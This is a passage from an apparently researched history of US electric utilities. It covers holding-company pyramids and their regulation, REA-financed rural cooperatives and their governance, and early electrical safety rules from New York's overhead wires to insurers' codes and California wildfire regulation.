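An operating company with a steady income could also lend cash to a parent that had trouble borrowing elsewhere. These loans did not enter the revenue formula, but they left the operating company with less money for new lines and at risk of not being repaid if the parent went bankrupt. Ralph Huitt, a political scientist, reports in *Natural Gas Regulation Under the Holding Company Act* that when parents lent to their subsidiaries, they usually charged high interest and sometimes compounded it monthly.

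### What a state commission could not reach

A commission that suspected the $30,000 fee in the example was too high had to find out what the service cost to provide. The operating company's books showed only what it had paid. The cost was in the records of the service company, which usually had its office in another state.

The commission often had no legal right to those records. The law then did not treat a company as a utility merely because it owned a utility's stock, according to the Energy Law Journal article *From Insull to Enron* (2005). Many holding companies were not incorporated and did no business in the states where their subsidiaries operated, a barrier that Jeffrey Knapp describes in *Effective State Regulation of Energy Utility Diversification*. In the FTC's view, operating companies had signed over so much of their work that states were left regulating a "hollow corporate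 shell."

New York tried to keep holding companies out with a 1907 law that barred non-utility companies from acquiring more than 10% of a gas or electric company in the state. In 1910 the state gave its commissions access to some of majority stockholders' records. But a 1918 change in the law helped holding companies expand, and by the late 1920s they dominated the electricity business outside New York City. The state's commission wrote in 1936 that no single state could supervise a holding company spread over several. Lisa Bradley, an energy lawyer, tells this history in *On the Acquisition of Upstream Interests in New York Energy Operating Companies*.

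The Supreme Court opened another gap in regulation in 1927, in *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Co.* A Rhode Island company sold power to a distributor in Attleboro, Massachusetts, at a price fixed by contract. Rhode Island's commission decided the price was too low and approved an increase. The Court struck down the increase because it directly burdened interstate commerce, which only Congress could regulate. Massachusetts could not set the price either, and Congress had given no federal agency the power to do so, so no one regulated wholesale sales across state lines. States could still regulate what households paid.

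*Attleboro* did not involve a holding company, but its rule was useful to holding companies. If one subsidiary generated power in one state and another distributed it in a neighboring state, the group was on both sides of the sale and could choose the price. But the rule did not cause the whole problem, because a parent could overcharge its subsidiaries for accounting or engineering without sending any power across a state border.

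Even the FTC had trouble getting the facts. Electric Bond and Share disputed the agency's authority to investigate it, and they were still arguing the question in federal court in 1932, four years after the inquiry began.

### Insull's collapse

Insull formed Middle West Utilities in 1912 to buy electric companies outside Chicago. It began with 140 small towns in southern Indiana and reached 400 communities in thirteen states within five years. Its capital structure gave Insull control for a small investment. *From Insull to Enron* cites an estimate that by 1930 he controlled at least half a billion dollars of assets with about $27 million, or around 5%. Other sources put the empire at $3 billion, partly because they used stock market boom prices.

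Insull and his associates held so few shares that an outsider could threaten their control. In late 1927 Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, began secretly buying stock in Insull's companies, and by mid-1928 he owned several times as much as Insull did. In response, Insull and his allies added a new company, Insull Utility Investments, at the top of the pyramid. They exchanged their shares for its stock, and it sold bonds and nonvoting stock to the public and used the money to secure control of the companies below. The press release said openly that the purpose was to perpetuate the existing management.

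But the new company's stockholders had the right to buy new common shares before the public, so an outsider with enough money could still build up a large stake. In September 1929, Insull formed a second top company, Corporation Securities of Chicago, and the two companies bought large blocks of each other's stock. Control was no longer cheap, because the boom had made the voting shares expensive.

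After the crash, President Hoover urged business leaders to keep investing, and Insull committed his companies to another $200 million of construction. He also agreed to buy out Eaton for $56 million. He could not raise the money by selling stock in a falling market, so the companies borrowed. The two top companies put up their shares as security for bank loans and had to pledge more as prices fell. When they ran out of shares to pledge, the banks took control. Middle West went into receivership in April 1932.

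Customers kept their electricity through the crash. Time magazine called Middle West, which served 5,321 towns and villages in 36 states, the chief casualty, and distinguished it from Insull's three sound Chicago companies. The public owned about $2.6 billion of Insull securities in 1932 and eventually lost $638 million, or 24%, according to a 1962 study by Arthur Taylor. Almost all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts rather than the operating companies, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the pyramid.

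*From Insull to Enron* attributes the collapse to Insull's determination to keep control, whatever it took. He does not seem to have built the top layers to enrich himself, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 1934.

### Hopson's twelve companies

Howard Hopson, who ran Associated Gas and Electric, is a clearer case of abuse. Huitt writes that Hopson offered securities to suit every kind of investor except those who wanted a say in the business. One chain of control in his group had twelve companies.

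Hopson likely used twelve companies because each additional one could issue its own securities and trade with the others, which made the group very hard for an outsider to follow. He did not need that many to get control cheaply, since at the rate in the earlier example, twelve links would let somebody control $100 million of assets with less than a cent. The FTC's list of the group's companies includes Associated Electric, Associated General Electric, Associated Gas & Electric Securities and Associated Utilities Investing. It also includes separate businesses for management, construction and purchasing, any of which could charge the operating companies.

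Associated Gas and Electric survived the worst of the Depression but went bankrupt in 1940, and a jury convicted Hopson of mail fraud the same year. By then federal investigators had the authority to examine a holding company's books, an authority the state commissions had lacked.

### How much of the industry they controlled

Several figures for the concentration of the industry are in circulation, and they measure different things:

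| Groups | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 40 largest, 1931 | 89% | All power output in the country |
| 16 largest, 1929–32 | 76.4% | Output of privately owned plants |
| 8 largest, 1932 | 73% | The investor-owned industry |
| 3 largest, 1929–32 | 44.5% | Output of privately owned plants |

The total behind the first figure includes power from city plants. Private companies produced about 94% of the country's electricity, so the 40 groups had roughly 95% of the private industry. The SEC took the figures for sixteen and three groups from the FTC. The top three were Electric Bond and Share, the Insull companies and J.P. Morgan's United Corporation.

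The shares of 73% for eight groups and only a little more for sixteen depend on which companies are counted as one group. United held minority stakes in several large groups that had their own managers, and counting them all together gives a higher share to fewer groups.

These figures include a utility's whole output in its holding company's total, even though the holding company might own very little of the utility. They also don't measure customers' choice of supplier, since a household had one electric company however many groups the industry had.

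### The case for holding companies

In 1940 James Bonbright, a Columbia University economist who studied holding companies, listed three advantages they offered. A large group could borrow on better terms than a small plant, plan a regional network around engineering needs instead of town boundaries, and hire specialists no small company could afford and send them wherever the group needed them. These were real benefits for a town with one worn-out generator. Insull also argued that investors in a holding company spread their risk over many places, so that a person could "put his eggs in more than one basket" with only one egg.

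The argument about risk was the weakest. Owning utilities in thirty states protected an investor against a factory closing in one town but not against a national depression, and the debt at each layer magnified the remaining risk.

The FTC doubted the other claimed benefits of holding companies. It noted that some independent private companies and city systems, especially the larger ones, did well without a holding company, and that many of the utilities the groups bought were big enough to hire their own experts. It concluded that holding companies had so far done the public more harm than good. Bonbright thought that their unsound finances had just about cancelled out their advantages. Neither judgment rested on a statistical test, which became possible only after the 1935 Act forced many groups to give up their subsidiaries.

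The three advantages did not all depend on the pyramid. Connecting neighboring towns required cooperation or a common owner within one region, but a group gained little engineering benefit from owning utilities a thousand miles apart. Utilities could share expertise without outside control. Healy said that after the FTC's findings became public, several large groups set up service companies that the operating companies owned jointly. Cheap capital is the best argument for holding companies, since a small utility with no national reputation had few other ways to borrow. But a single holding company could provide it by selling its own bonds and lending the money to its subsidiaries, without six or eight more companies stacked on top.

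## How rural cooperatives brought power to farms

Holding companies could raise money more cheaply than small utilities could, but they put little of it into lines for farms. In 1935, 53 years after Pearl Street opened, only 10.9% of farms had service from a central station, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's (REA) own history. Nearly all the others got power over the next twenty years or so, many from rural cooperatives that borrowed from the REA.

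### What a mile of line cost

A mile of power line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city, but "in the country the average is three customers to a mile," a General Electric magazine reported in 1925. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) quotes the passage to explain why private companies held back from serving rural areas.

Suppose a mile of rural line costs $2,000, and the company borrows the money at 6% for 25 years. It has to pay about $156 a year. If three farms share the line, each owes $4.35 a month before using any electricity, compared with 13 cents each for 100 city customers. The average American household at the time paid about $2.80 for 50 kilowatt-hours, so a farm's share of the line alone would cost more than that household's whole bill.

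Most companies that did serve farms made the farmer pay for the line, usually at $2,000 to $3,000 a mile, and then charged more for the power than city customers paid. They also doubted that farmers would use much electricity. The industry's trade body oversaw one trial that ran lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. In a second trial, at Red Wing, Minnesota, eight farms had free use of electric appliances and machinery between 1923 and 1928, and they used 50% more power than the organizers had predicted. But eight farms with free equipment were a poor guide to what an ordinary farmer would buy.

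Neufeld's *Selling Power* offers another reason, which concerns competition between utilities rather than the farmers themselves. City companies had raced to claim territory while they had rivals. Once holding companies had bought up those rivals, as Econ Focus summarizes his argument, no one else was likely to take the countryside, so a company could wait to serve it.

### Cooke's talks with the utilities

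Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order on May 11, 1935, as a relief agency with $100 million to spend. Its first head, Morris Cooke, was an engineer who had calculated for New York State that rural lines could cost $300 to $1,500 less per mile than the power companies claimed. Cooke still expected the companies to do 90% of the work, according to *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*, from NRECA, the cooperatives' national association. He met the companies' leaders nine days after the order.

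In July a committee of utility executives offered to build lines with federal loans at $1,356 a mile, a figure reported by RE Magazine, the cooperatives' trade magazine. The committee said private companies could use the whole $100 million. It also argued that farmers' real difficulty was the cost of wiring and appliances rather than the price of power, and that very few farms that needed electricity for major work lacked it. At the time, 89% of farms had no service. Cooke thought the companies' rates would be too high for farmers and turned the offer down.

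The committee had a point about wiring and appliances. Congress later let the REA lend for both, and according to Econ Focus, a 2020 article by Lee, Miguel and Wolfram found that this credit was crucial to the program's success.

City utilities were no more willing. In November, 152 of their representatives told Cooke that they feared higher rates and disputes over territory. But a cooperative in Alcorn County, Mississippi, was doing better than expected. It had started in 1934 with a $154,000 loan from the TVA, and its farmers, many of them poor tenants, soon used more electricity than the townspeople. Three of Cooke's first four loans went to cooperatives and the fourth to a town.

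The Rural Electrification Act of May 1936 authorized the agency to lend $40 million a year for ten years. Loans could run for 25 years at the government's own long-term interest rate, and public bodies and cooperatives had priority. The loans could fund service only in places with 1,500 people or fewer, and the administrator had to certify that each borrower could repay. Many private companies never applied because they thought the REA's limits on rates would make the lines unprofitable. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that cooperatives received 90% of the money.

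### One cooperative, step by step

The Pedernales Electric Cooperative, incorporated in May 1938 in the hill country of central Texas, was an early borrower and is now the country's largest electric cooperative. Many states had no law suited to such a business, so REA lawyers drafted a model law in 1937, and 23 states had adopted it by 1940. It exempted cooperatives from regulation by state commissions, on the theory that customers who owned their utility would regulate it themselves.

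Next, households signed up by paying $5 each. That was a lot of money for a farm family in the Depression, but it was the most they could lose if the venture failed. Lyndon Johnson, the district's new congressman, canvassed the area with a rancher named Babe Smith, according to a marker in the Historical Marker Database. By July the cooperative had about 3,000 paid members.

That was too few for a loan, because the REA wanted at least three members per mile of line and Pedernales had fewer than two. Johnson took the case to Roosevelt, who told the agency to make an exception. In September the REA lent about $1.3 million for some 1,800 miles of line, its largest loan up to then, according to Pedernales Electric Cooperative's *PEC celebrates 85 years of powering the Texas Hill Country*. At 3% over 25 years, the payments would be about $75,000 a year, or roughly $2.10 a month for each family.

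The low payment depended on cheap line as well as cheap credit. The REA's engineers used stronger wire that could span longer gaps, which cut the number of poles per mile from about 30 to 18. Crews followed one another along the road, one staking the pole sites and others digging the holes, setting the poles and stringing the wire. A crew could finish three miles on a good day. By 1939 the average cost was under $825 a mile. If the earlier company's line had cost $825 a mile instead of $2,000, each farm's share would have fallen from $4.35 a month to $1.79. Cutting the interest rate from 6% to 3% as well would have brought it to $1.32, so most of the saving came from cheaper construction.

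Cooperatives needed landowners' permission to run a line across their fields, and the REA refused to let them pay members for it. Volunteers therefore had to collect a signed easement from every owner along the route.

The cooperative also needed electricity to sell. Power was the largest cost for most REA borrowers, about three-quarters of their spending, and the agency aimed for a wholesale price of around one cent per kilowatt-hour. If a private company asked too much, the REA could threaten to finance a generating plant. Pedernales bought its power from the Lower Colorado River Authority, a public agency that built dams nearby. The first section of line went live in late October 1939 and served 422 members, according to the Harper Herald's *Pedernales Electric Cooperative Begins Service*.

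Members elected the board, which hired the manager. The loan payments came out of members' electric bills. Cooperatives kept running costs down by letting members read their own meters, and many farmers paid ahead after the harvest.

### What the loans did for farms

Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 mostly rural counties, in the regions where the REA did most of its early lending, before the program and just after its first round of loans. For each outcome, such as the value of crops, they estimated:

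**change in log outcome = a + b × (REA loans per farm) + controls**

The number b measures how much more an outcome grew in counties that received larger loans. The controls were each county's starting conditions, the money it received from other New Deal programs, and its distance from the nearest power plant and transmission line in 1935. Distance mattered because projects near existing lines were cheaper to supply, so the REA preferred them.

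The average loan in counties that received any was $77 per farm, in 1967 dollars. The 1930s were bad for nearly all these counties, so the loans mostly made their declines smaller. The table gives changes over the decade in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

| Average in counties with loans | Actual change | Estimated change without loans |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of farm output | −13 | −16 |
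| Output per farm | −5 | −10 |
| Machinery per farm | −2 | −6 |
| Land and buildings per acre | −18 | −23 |

Crops did better than farm output as a whole. Their total value rose in these counties, and the loans account for about 56% of the rise. The loans also account for about 13% of the fall in infant deaths. They had small effects outside farming. They slightly reduced the fall in retail sales per person and raised the number of manufacturing firms by about 4%, but had no clear effect on factory earnings or population. Retail earnings fell further where the loans were larger.

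The loans were not random, so more energetic counties might have both organized cooperatives and recovered faster. Distance from the grid explains only about 3% of the variation in lending, and such differences between counties could explain much of the rest. Kitchens and Fishback checked whether the later loans "predicted" changes in the 1920s, before the REA existed. With the controls included, they did not, which is reassuring, though the 1920s data covered only some of the outcomes.

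The typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for 800 customers. Kitchens and Fishback compare its payments at the REA's 3% with those at 5%, the usual farm mortgage rate. The difference over 25 years was worth about $43,000 when the loan was made, or 19% of the loan. The government took a risk but lost very little. At the end of 1942, 3% of borrowers were behind on interest and 0.7% on principal, while more than half were ahead of schedule on principal. By contrast, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a New Deal lender to homeowners, foreclosed on a fifth of its loans.

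Lewis and Severnini followed 2,162 rural counties for much longer, from 1930 to 2000. They used the opening of large power plants to identify which counties got electricity sooner. Farm customers took less than a tenth of such a plant's output, so companies probably didn't choose the sites to serve them. In the short run, electricity raised property values and farm employment but did little for other businesses. By 2000, counties that got access early had 15% more people than similar counties that got it late. Much of the added employment was in construction, services and trade.

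They also estimate that the average farm household would have given up 24% of its yearly income for electricity, and that about 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions rather than better farming. The 24% is rough because they scaled it up from small differences in land values, but it suggests that lines were worth building even where there were fewer than four farms per mile. The study measures access to electricity from any supplier, so it doesn't show that cooperatives were better than other owners.

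### How much private companies had already done

The historian Richard Hirsh thinks the usual story gives the government too much credit for electrifying farms. *Powering American Farms* (2022), Virginia Tech's summary of his book, states that private companies quadrupled the number of farms they served between 1923 and 1933 and wired more farms than the REA did until 1950. Utility-funded university engineers worked out how electricity could pay for itself on a farm, and the REA later used their research. In 1937 the agency acknowledged that about two-thirds of its borrowers' wholesale power came from private utilities.

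The number of farms with electric service did grow before the REA, but from a low base. The American Conservative's *America on the Grid* (2022) gives Hirsh's counts as 130,000 farms with service in 1920 and 709,449 at the end of 1932, out of roughly 6 million. That is about 48,000 more farms a year, while REA borrowers connected about 956,000 in five years, or roughly 190,000 a year. The private companies might have sped up, since an industry forecast in the late 1920s had 3 million farms connected by 1938. But the same forecast expected 1 million by the end of 1932, and the actual count fell short partly because of the Depression.

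In a review, Casey Cater (2023) accepts Hirsh's argument that utilities did not ignore farmers, but objects that Hirsh often takes the industry's promoters at their word. Cater notes that Hirsh reports how little the companies spent, and that the movement for public power pushed them to take an interest at all. Leah Glaser (2023), in another review, wanted to hear more from the farmers that private companies served. The count of farms wired by 1950 has another weakness as evidence of what private companies would have done alone, because after 1935 they were often building lines to keep a cooperative out.

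### Spite lines, federal lenders and bought power

Sometimes a private company heard that farmers were organizing and quickly built a line, known as a spite line, to the best customers. Suppose a cooperative plans 100 miles of line for 300 members. If a company takes 20 miles with 120 of the farms, the cooperative has 180 members on 80 miles, or 2.25 per mile, and no longer meets the REA's rule. The remaining farms might then get no service from anyone. Cooperatives also built the easier routes first because they had loans to repay, and early on they turned away many farmers who lived too far from the line.

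Companies also fought the sign-up campaigns. They sent people to meetings to ask what would happen to farmers if the cooperative defaulted. These questions frightened enough people to delay some cooperatives and stop others from forming.

Federal loans gave the REA control over how the cooperatives were run. It approved and trained their managers and accountants and set their bookkeeping rules, which probably helps explain the repayment record. Its influence over power supply lasted much longer. From the 1940s it increasingly lent to larger cooperatives, owned by the local ones, that built power plants and transmission lines. As security for these loans, it required the local cooperatives to buy most or all of their power from the new plants.

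Those contracts often cover 95% of a cooperative's needs and can last fifty years. NineStar Connect, an Indiana cooperative, has one that runs to 2060, according to *Grassroots Democracies?*, a 2023 draft chapter on cooperative and public power. Even if members elect a new board that wants cheaper or cleaner power, the board can't buy it elsewhere without paying to leave the contract. In 2020, Delta-Montrose Electric in Colorado agreed to a $62.5 million deal to end its contract.

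### Who controlled the boards

The REA's model law left most election rules to each cooperative's bylaws. A board could allow proxy voting, in which members sign over their votes, or appoint the committee that decided who could run. It could also require a minimum attendance, or quorum, for an election to count.

At Pedernales, a nominating committee chosen by the board controlled who got on the ballot from 1976 to 2007. The general manager, Bennie Fuelberg, had held the job for more than thirty years and made $1.4 million in 2007. The board's president had received $1 million since 2001, had no office at the cooperative and admitted he knew little about the business. A law firm on the cooperative's payroll passed money to relatives of directors and managers, including Fuelberg's brother. The cooperative had hundreds of millions of dollars in surplus and had paid none of it back to members,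 who legally owned it.

Members began to protest in 2007, after newspaper reports and lawsuits, but every director up for election that summer was re-elected. The president and Fuelberg did not announce that they would step down until prosecutors had opened an investigation and state legislators had threatened new laws. Fuelberg and the cooperative's lawyer were later convicted of fraud, though an appeals court threw out part of the case against the lawyer. The new management opened board meetings and weakened the nominating committee. The members had the formal power to remove the managers, but in this case the managers left only under pressure from outsiders with legal authority.

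In parts of the South, white-dominated boards used the rules to keep control of cooperatives with many Black members. Black Warrior Electric serves about 26,000 customers in central Alabama, including part of the Black Belt, a largely Black farming region. It could hold an election only if 5% of its members came to the annual meeting. In 2016 it held the meeting on a Friday morning, when many people were at work, and a company lawyer declared that too few had come. The board reappointed itself, as it had for decades. The general manager admitted under oath that no meeting had had a quorum since 1950. After members sued and organized, the board allowed voting by mail, and in November 2017 about 3,100 members took part in the first election in more than sixty years. Two of the nine directors are now Black.

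The same form of ownership produced a different result at Roanoke Electric in North Carolina. Its members are mostly Black and poor, and after decades of organizing they have a majority-Black board. But even there, few members vote. ILSR, a research group that favors local ownership, found in federal data from 2006 to 2011 that turnout was below 10% at more than 70% of electric cooperatives. Roanoke averaged 4%. The cooperative on Kauai averaged 31%, one of the highest rates in the country.

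Proxies matter a great deal when few members vote. In 2009, Randy Wilson became the first person in 71 years to run against a sitting director at Jackson Energy in Kentucky. The cooperative collected hundreds of proxies and handed them to people at the meeting. Wilson lost by 740 votes to 151, with fewer than 2% of members voting. The cooperative banned proxies soon afterward, and a challenger beat an incumbent in 2013.

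Online voting raises turnout somewhat. Some cooperatives that adopted it have reached 28%, according to Oklahoma State University Extension's *Online voting for cooperatives*. At NineStar, early and online voting tripled the previous record, to 1,700 of about 17,000 members.

Cooperative members can act quickly when they know how their utility is being run. In 2018 a South Carolina newspaper reported that the part-time directors of Tri-County Electric were each paid at least $45,000 a year, and that one had claimed pay for working on February 30. About 1,600 members petitioned for a special meeting, where members voted overwhelmingly to fire the board. The state then required cooperatives to disclose directors' pay and banned proxy voting.

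## Who made electricity safe

The members of Tri-County Electric could fire their directors because they owned the cooperative. Many people endangered by electric wires had no vote. A pedestrian under a loose wire might be neither a shareholder nor a customer, and a lineman worked for managers he had not chosen. Their safety depended mostly on outsiders who could penalize a careless owner, such as city officials, insurers, courts and state commissions.

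### New York's overhead wires

The Brush company lit part of Broadway with arc lamps in 1880, according to the NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. Such companies hung their wires on poles, which cost much less than burying insulated lines in trenches, according to a City University of New York history site. Each arc lamp needed about 50 volts, and companies usually put forty on one circuit, which took 2,000 volts. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, a November 1889 magazine article, Edison calculated that four circuits of ten lamps would need only 500 volts each but two and a half times as much copper. Companies therefore saved on copper by using a voltage that was more dangerous to passers-by.

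New York State ordered its largest cities to bury their wires in 1884 and gave the companies until November 1885. Nobody could comply that fast. A second law set up a commission to plan underground conduits, and an 1887 law added the mayor to the commission and created the Board of Electrical Control. Once the conduits under a street were ready, the companies had 90 days to move their wires before the city took them down.

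Burying New York's wires went slowly, and the companies resisted it. After the blizzard of March 1888 brought down poles all over the city, Brush threatened to leave New York if it had to bury its lines. That April, a 15-year-old peddler named Moses Streiffer died after grabbing a dangling wire on East Broadway. Mandelstam's *Invisible but Essential* quotes a newspaper editorial that called it almost a pity that the victim was not a millionaire, since a rich man's death might have got the wires buried.

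On October 8, 1889, a live wire killed the lineman Charles Erdmann. Three days later John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, died on the wires at Chambers and Centre Streets, and his body hung above a crowd of thousands for more than an hour. Three days after that, according to the History News Network, Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the high-voltage arc lights off. The commissioner of public works began tearing down badly insulated wires. Three lighting companies won an injunction barring the city from removing a defective wire without first giving the company written notice and a reasonable time for repairs.

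Appeal judges in the New York Supreme Court threw out the injunction before the end of the year in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*. The companies blamed the Board of Electrical Control, which they said had refused them repair permits. The judges answered that the companies could have gone to court for the permits, and that the dispute over repairs had ended in August anyway. A badly insulated wire was a public nuisance, so the commissioner, or any other citizen, could remove it without notice, but whoever removed it could owe damages if the wire turned out to be safe. The judges also ruled that the companies, rather than the city, had to inspect the wires for defects, and that the law held the companies to "the highest degree of diligence."

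After that the courts granted no further injunctions, and CUNY reports that all the poles came down over the next few years, but Mandelstam writes that many overhead lines lasted for decades. The 1885 law let officials leave wires overhead in thinly settled districts, which may explain the difference.

### Edison's interest in the accidents

Edison opposed burying high-voltage wires. He argued that no insulation could hold such a current for long, so burial would only move the deaths from the streets to manholes, houses and shops. He cited nearly 100 deaths and wanted the law to limit direct current to 600 or 700 volts and to ban alternating current.

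Those rules would have ruined some of Edison's rivals and cost his own company almost nothing, because its New York network never ran above 220 volts and its wires were already underground. Westinghouse had built its business on alternating current. In *Electricity Made Safe*, an interview that the New York World ran nine days after Feeks died, Edison promoted his low-voltage system and described the dangers of the others. In November, in a note on the *Letter from Jacob Hobart Herrick to Thomas Alva Edison*, he asked whether the Evening Post could report that United States Illuminating had no right to overhead wires.

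Edison was right that insulation wears out, but he overstated the difference between the two currents. He wrote that alternating current through any living body meant instant death. The federal Bureau of Standards' *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918) lists 100 typical electrical accidents from the newspapers of 1913. Two men were revived by artificial respiration after a rod they were carrying touched an 11,000-volt line. Another man died in a wet garage when he touched a worn lamp cord. The electric company said the cord carried no more than 110 volts, so Edison's voltage limit would not have saved him.

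Edison's proposed limit of 700 volts would also have ruled out the long transmission lines that later let one large plant serve many towns. His other proposal was better in hindsight. He wanted one public body to have clear authority over electrical safety and a corps of inspectors to enforce its rules, as New York already had for steam boilers.

### What fire insurers could do

No single body got that authority. By 1918 several outside checks overlapped instead:

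| Check | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | What a violation could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street rules | State legislature and city boards | City officials | Loss of the wire |
| National Electrical Code (1897) | Fire insurers and electrical trade groups | Insurers' inspectors and city electricians | Higher premiums, or no insurance |
| National Electrical Safety Code (1916) | Federal Bureau of Standards | State commissions, city inspectors and casualty insurers | State orders or higher premiums |
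| Work rules for linemen (1914) | Bureau of Standards, with advice from companies and workers | Employers and some state commissions | Injury payments and higher premiums |
| Liability and compensation law | Courts and legislatures | Injured people and their families | Damages or compensation |

Fire insurers had a direct interest in good wiring because they paid when bad wiring burned a building down. In August 1890, representatives of more than a hundred insurance companies met the big electrical manufacturers at Cape May, New Jersey. They agreed on the outline of a common code and set up a joint body to keep it current. The body's president, an insurance man, never reconvened it, and the insurers went on changing the rules without the electrical companies.

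The companies objected less to the rules than to how often they changed. In March 1896 the utilities' trade body convened the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in New York, where the trade body's president complained that companies often had to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules. A lasting national code would save them money. The delegates included five from the trade body and two from General Electric, along with insurers, architects, fire engineers and the telephone and telegraph companies. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* notes that William Merrill, the founder of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products for the insurers, also attended.

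The National Electrical Code of 1897 was published as the rules of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association, although the electrical companies had helped write it. The insurers had reason to stop the companies from weakening the rules, because insurers would have paid for the fires that weak rules allowed.

Insurers also influenced which parts electricians used. In 1899 the Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, published a list of approved electrical fittings and revised it every quarter. Anything off the list needed special approval. The companies also advised mill owners to write the National Electrical Code into every contract for electrical work. This gave the owner a legal claim against a contractor who ignored the code, even if no legislature had adopted it.

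The fire code did much less to protect people from electric shock. City inspectors had used it for years, and the Bureau of Standards found that they paid far more attention to preventing fires than to preventing accidents, for which they had no adequate rules.

### A code to prevent accidents

With authorization from Congress, the Bureau began to study electrical hazards in 1913. In several of the accidents it collected, a high-voltage line outside a building touched a low-voltage or telephone wire, and an ordinary object indoors killed or maimed someone. One man died when he picked up his telephone, and the doctor who came to help died when he used the same telephone to call for assistance.

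Part of the remedy was grounding, which means connecting a circuit or a metal case to the earth. If a 2,300-volt wire falls on a grounded household circuit, much of the current can flow into the earth through that connection instead of through someone touching a lamp. The fault may also draw enough current to blow a fuse and cut the power. In the code's first years, Colorado and Indiana adopted its rules for grounding low-voltage circuits.

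Other accidents on the list came from neglect. One man died while trying to move a broken wire away from children, ten days after someone reportedly told the company it was down. In another case, a fire chief asked a power company to shut off lines near a burning building, and the company refused. The lines burned through and fell on a wire clothesline, which killed a man in his back yard.

The Bureau compared state laws, city ordinances, company rules and foreign regulations, and spent more than two years showing drafts to the organizations the code would affect. *The New York conference on the National Electrical Safety Code* (Rosa, 1916) describes two weeks of meetings in New York in the fall of 1915. The original plan was a conference in Washington that same week, with delegates from insurers and from electrical and telephone companies. The Bureau issued the revised code for trial in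 November 1916.

The Bureau could not make anyone obey the code. It asked state commissions rather than legislatures to adopt the code, because a commission could update its order as the technology changed. By early 1918 most of the commissions on the Bureau's list had only recommended the code or used it as a reference, but Wisconsin had issued a binding order based on it, and Pennsylvania's labor department had put most of it into force.

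Insurers gave the code some force where states did not. Casualty insurers, which covered injuries, raised their rates for missing safeguards and lowered them for extra ones. Surcharges were larger for more dangerous defects, so a company saved the most by fixing its worst hazards first. A commission that treated every violation alike would not have created that incentive. The insurers' bureau for workers' compensation used the code to set rates for power stations and lines.

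### Inspectors, lawsuits and linemen

A city could act against a dangerous or illegal wire without waiting for an accident. In *Dowley v. Schiffer*, a New York lighting company had supplied a customer for about six weeks through an overhead connection that lacked a permit before the commissioner of public works had it cut down. But cities used their powers unevenly. Some ordinances limited inspectors to factories and similar buildings, while others also covered power stations and street lines.

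Lawsuits came after the harm. The 1889 decision treated neglected wires as gross negligence, which strengthened an injured person's argument for damages, and it warned that a city might be liable if it left a known danger in the street. Compensation laws then made employers pay for many workplace injuries even if the worker could not prove fault. Because employers and their insurers had to pay for more accidents, they had more reason to prevent them. The Bureau said the spread of these laws had made safety rules urgent for the state commissions.

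Thousands of small companies had no printed safety rules, according to the Bureau of Standards' *Safety Rules to Be Observed in the Operation of Electrical Equipment* (1915). Companies that did have rules often wrote them after an accident of their own, so people could die at one company after another before each adopted the same rule. The Bureau's rules let every company learn from accidents at the others.

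When a job required a dead line, the foreman asked the chief operator to cut the current. The operator opened the switches that fed the line and tagged them so that nobody would close them by mistake. Workers then grounded the line in case it came alive anyway. The crew could start only with permission. When the work was done, the foreman reported the line clear, and only then could anyone remove the tags and restore service. If several crews were working on the same line, each had to report separately.

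The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the linemen's union, was among the organizations that helped with the code. By the Bureau's account, the utilities' trade body had a larger part in the work rules. Its accident committee reprinted the Bureau's 1914 draft with its own changes, collected comments from companies and settled the final text with the Bureau. Some of the rules were worded as recommendations. Employers "shall" give each worker a copy of the rules, but two workers "should" be provided on live lines above 750 volts in wet weather or at night. A state that adopted the rules would have had trouble punishing a company that sent one man out alone in those conditions.

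### Did it matter who owned the wires?

Most of these checks worked the same way whoever owned the utility. A fuse that failed an insurer's test failed it whether the plant belonged to a city or a private company. Today a cooperative engineer sits on the main committee for the safety code, according to the Tennessee Electric Cooperative Association's *The Evolution of Safe Electricity*. An official of the municipal utilities' association has served as the code's chair, according to IEEE Standards University.

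Ownership did affect who could enforce the rules. Many state commissions had no authority over municipal utilities, and the model cooperative law exempted cooperatives from commission regulation, so a safety order might bind a private company but not a neighboring municipal or cooperative utility. A city inspector could cut a private company's wire, but when he inspected the city's own plant, he and its manager might both report to the mayor. City government was also part of the problem in New York, where the city's electrical expert found 19 wires on the roof of City Hall, of which five belonged to the police and four were dead. On the other hand, a mayor could lose the next election over a death caused by the city's plant, a risk that utility executives did not face.

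Accident rates by owner would help settle which of these effects was larger, but the Bureau's list of 100 accidents does not give them. It sorts victims into workers and the public, and accidents into those inside and outside buildings. The Bureau chose the cases as examples and warned that they did not show how many accidents happened. In 1915 it had complained that most states and companies handled accident reports badly, so a fair count for the period would be hard to make.

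Data on prices and efficiency cannot show whether public or private plants were safer. Hausman and Neufeld found that city plants of the 1890s were more efficient than private ones, but a plant that skimped on insulation and guards would also have looked efficient, at least until a fatal accident.

### Wildfires in California

Later evidence comes mostly from investor-owned companies. Joseph's *Case study* (2023) examines the rules meant to keep California's three big investor-owned utilities from starting wildfires. Joseph wrote it in about 65 hours to inform safety standards for AI companies, relying partly on interviews with four people, including the author's father. The study does not compare these companies with city utilities or cooperatives, and the rules may have changed since October 2023.

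Power lines had started fires that killed hundreds of people and did billions of dollars of damage. Effective rules still took five to ten years or more to reach all three companies after the danger was clear. Regulators generally tightened the rules for a company only after it had caused a disaster. The experts Joseph interviewed thought the companies cared somewhat about public welfare and their reputations, but said profit best explained most decisions, including persistent underspending on maintenance, especially at Pacific Gas and Electric, the largest of the three.

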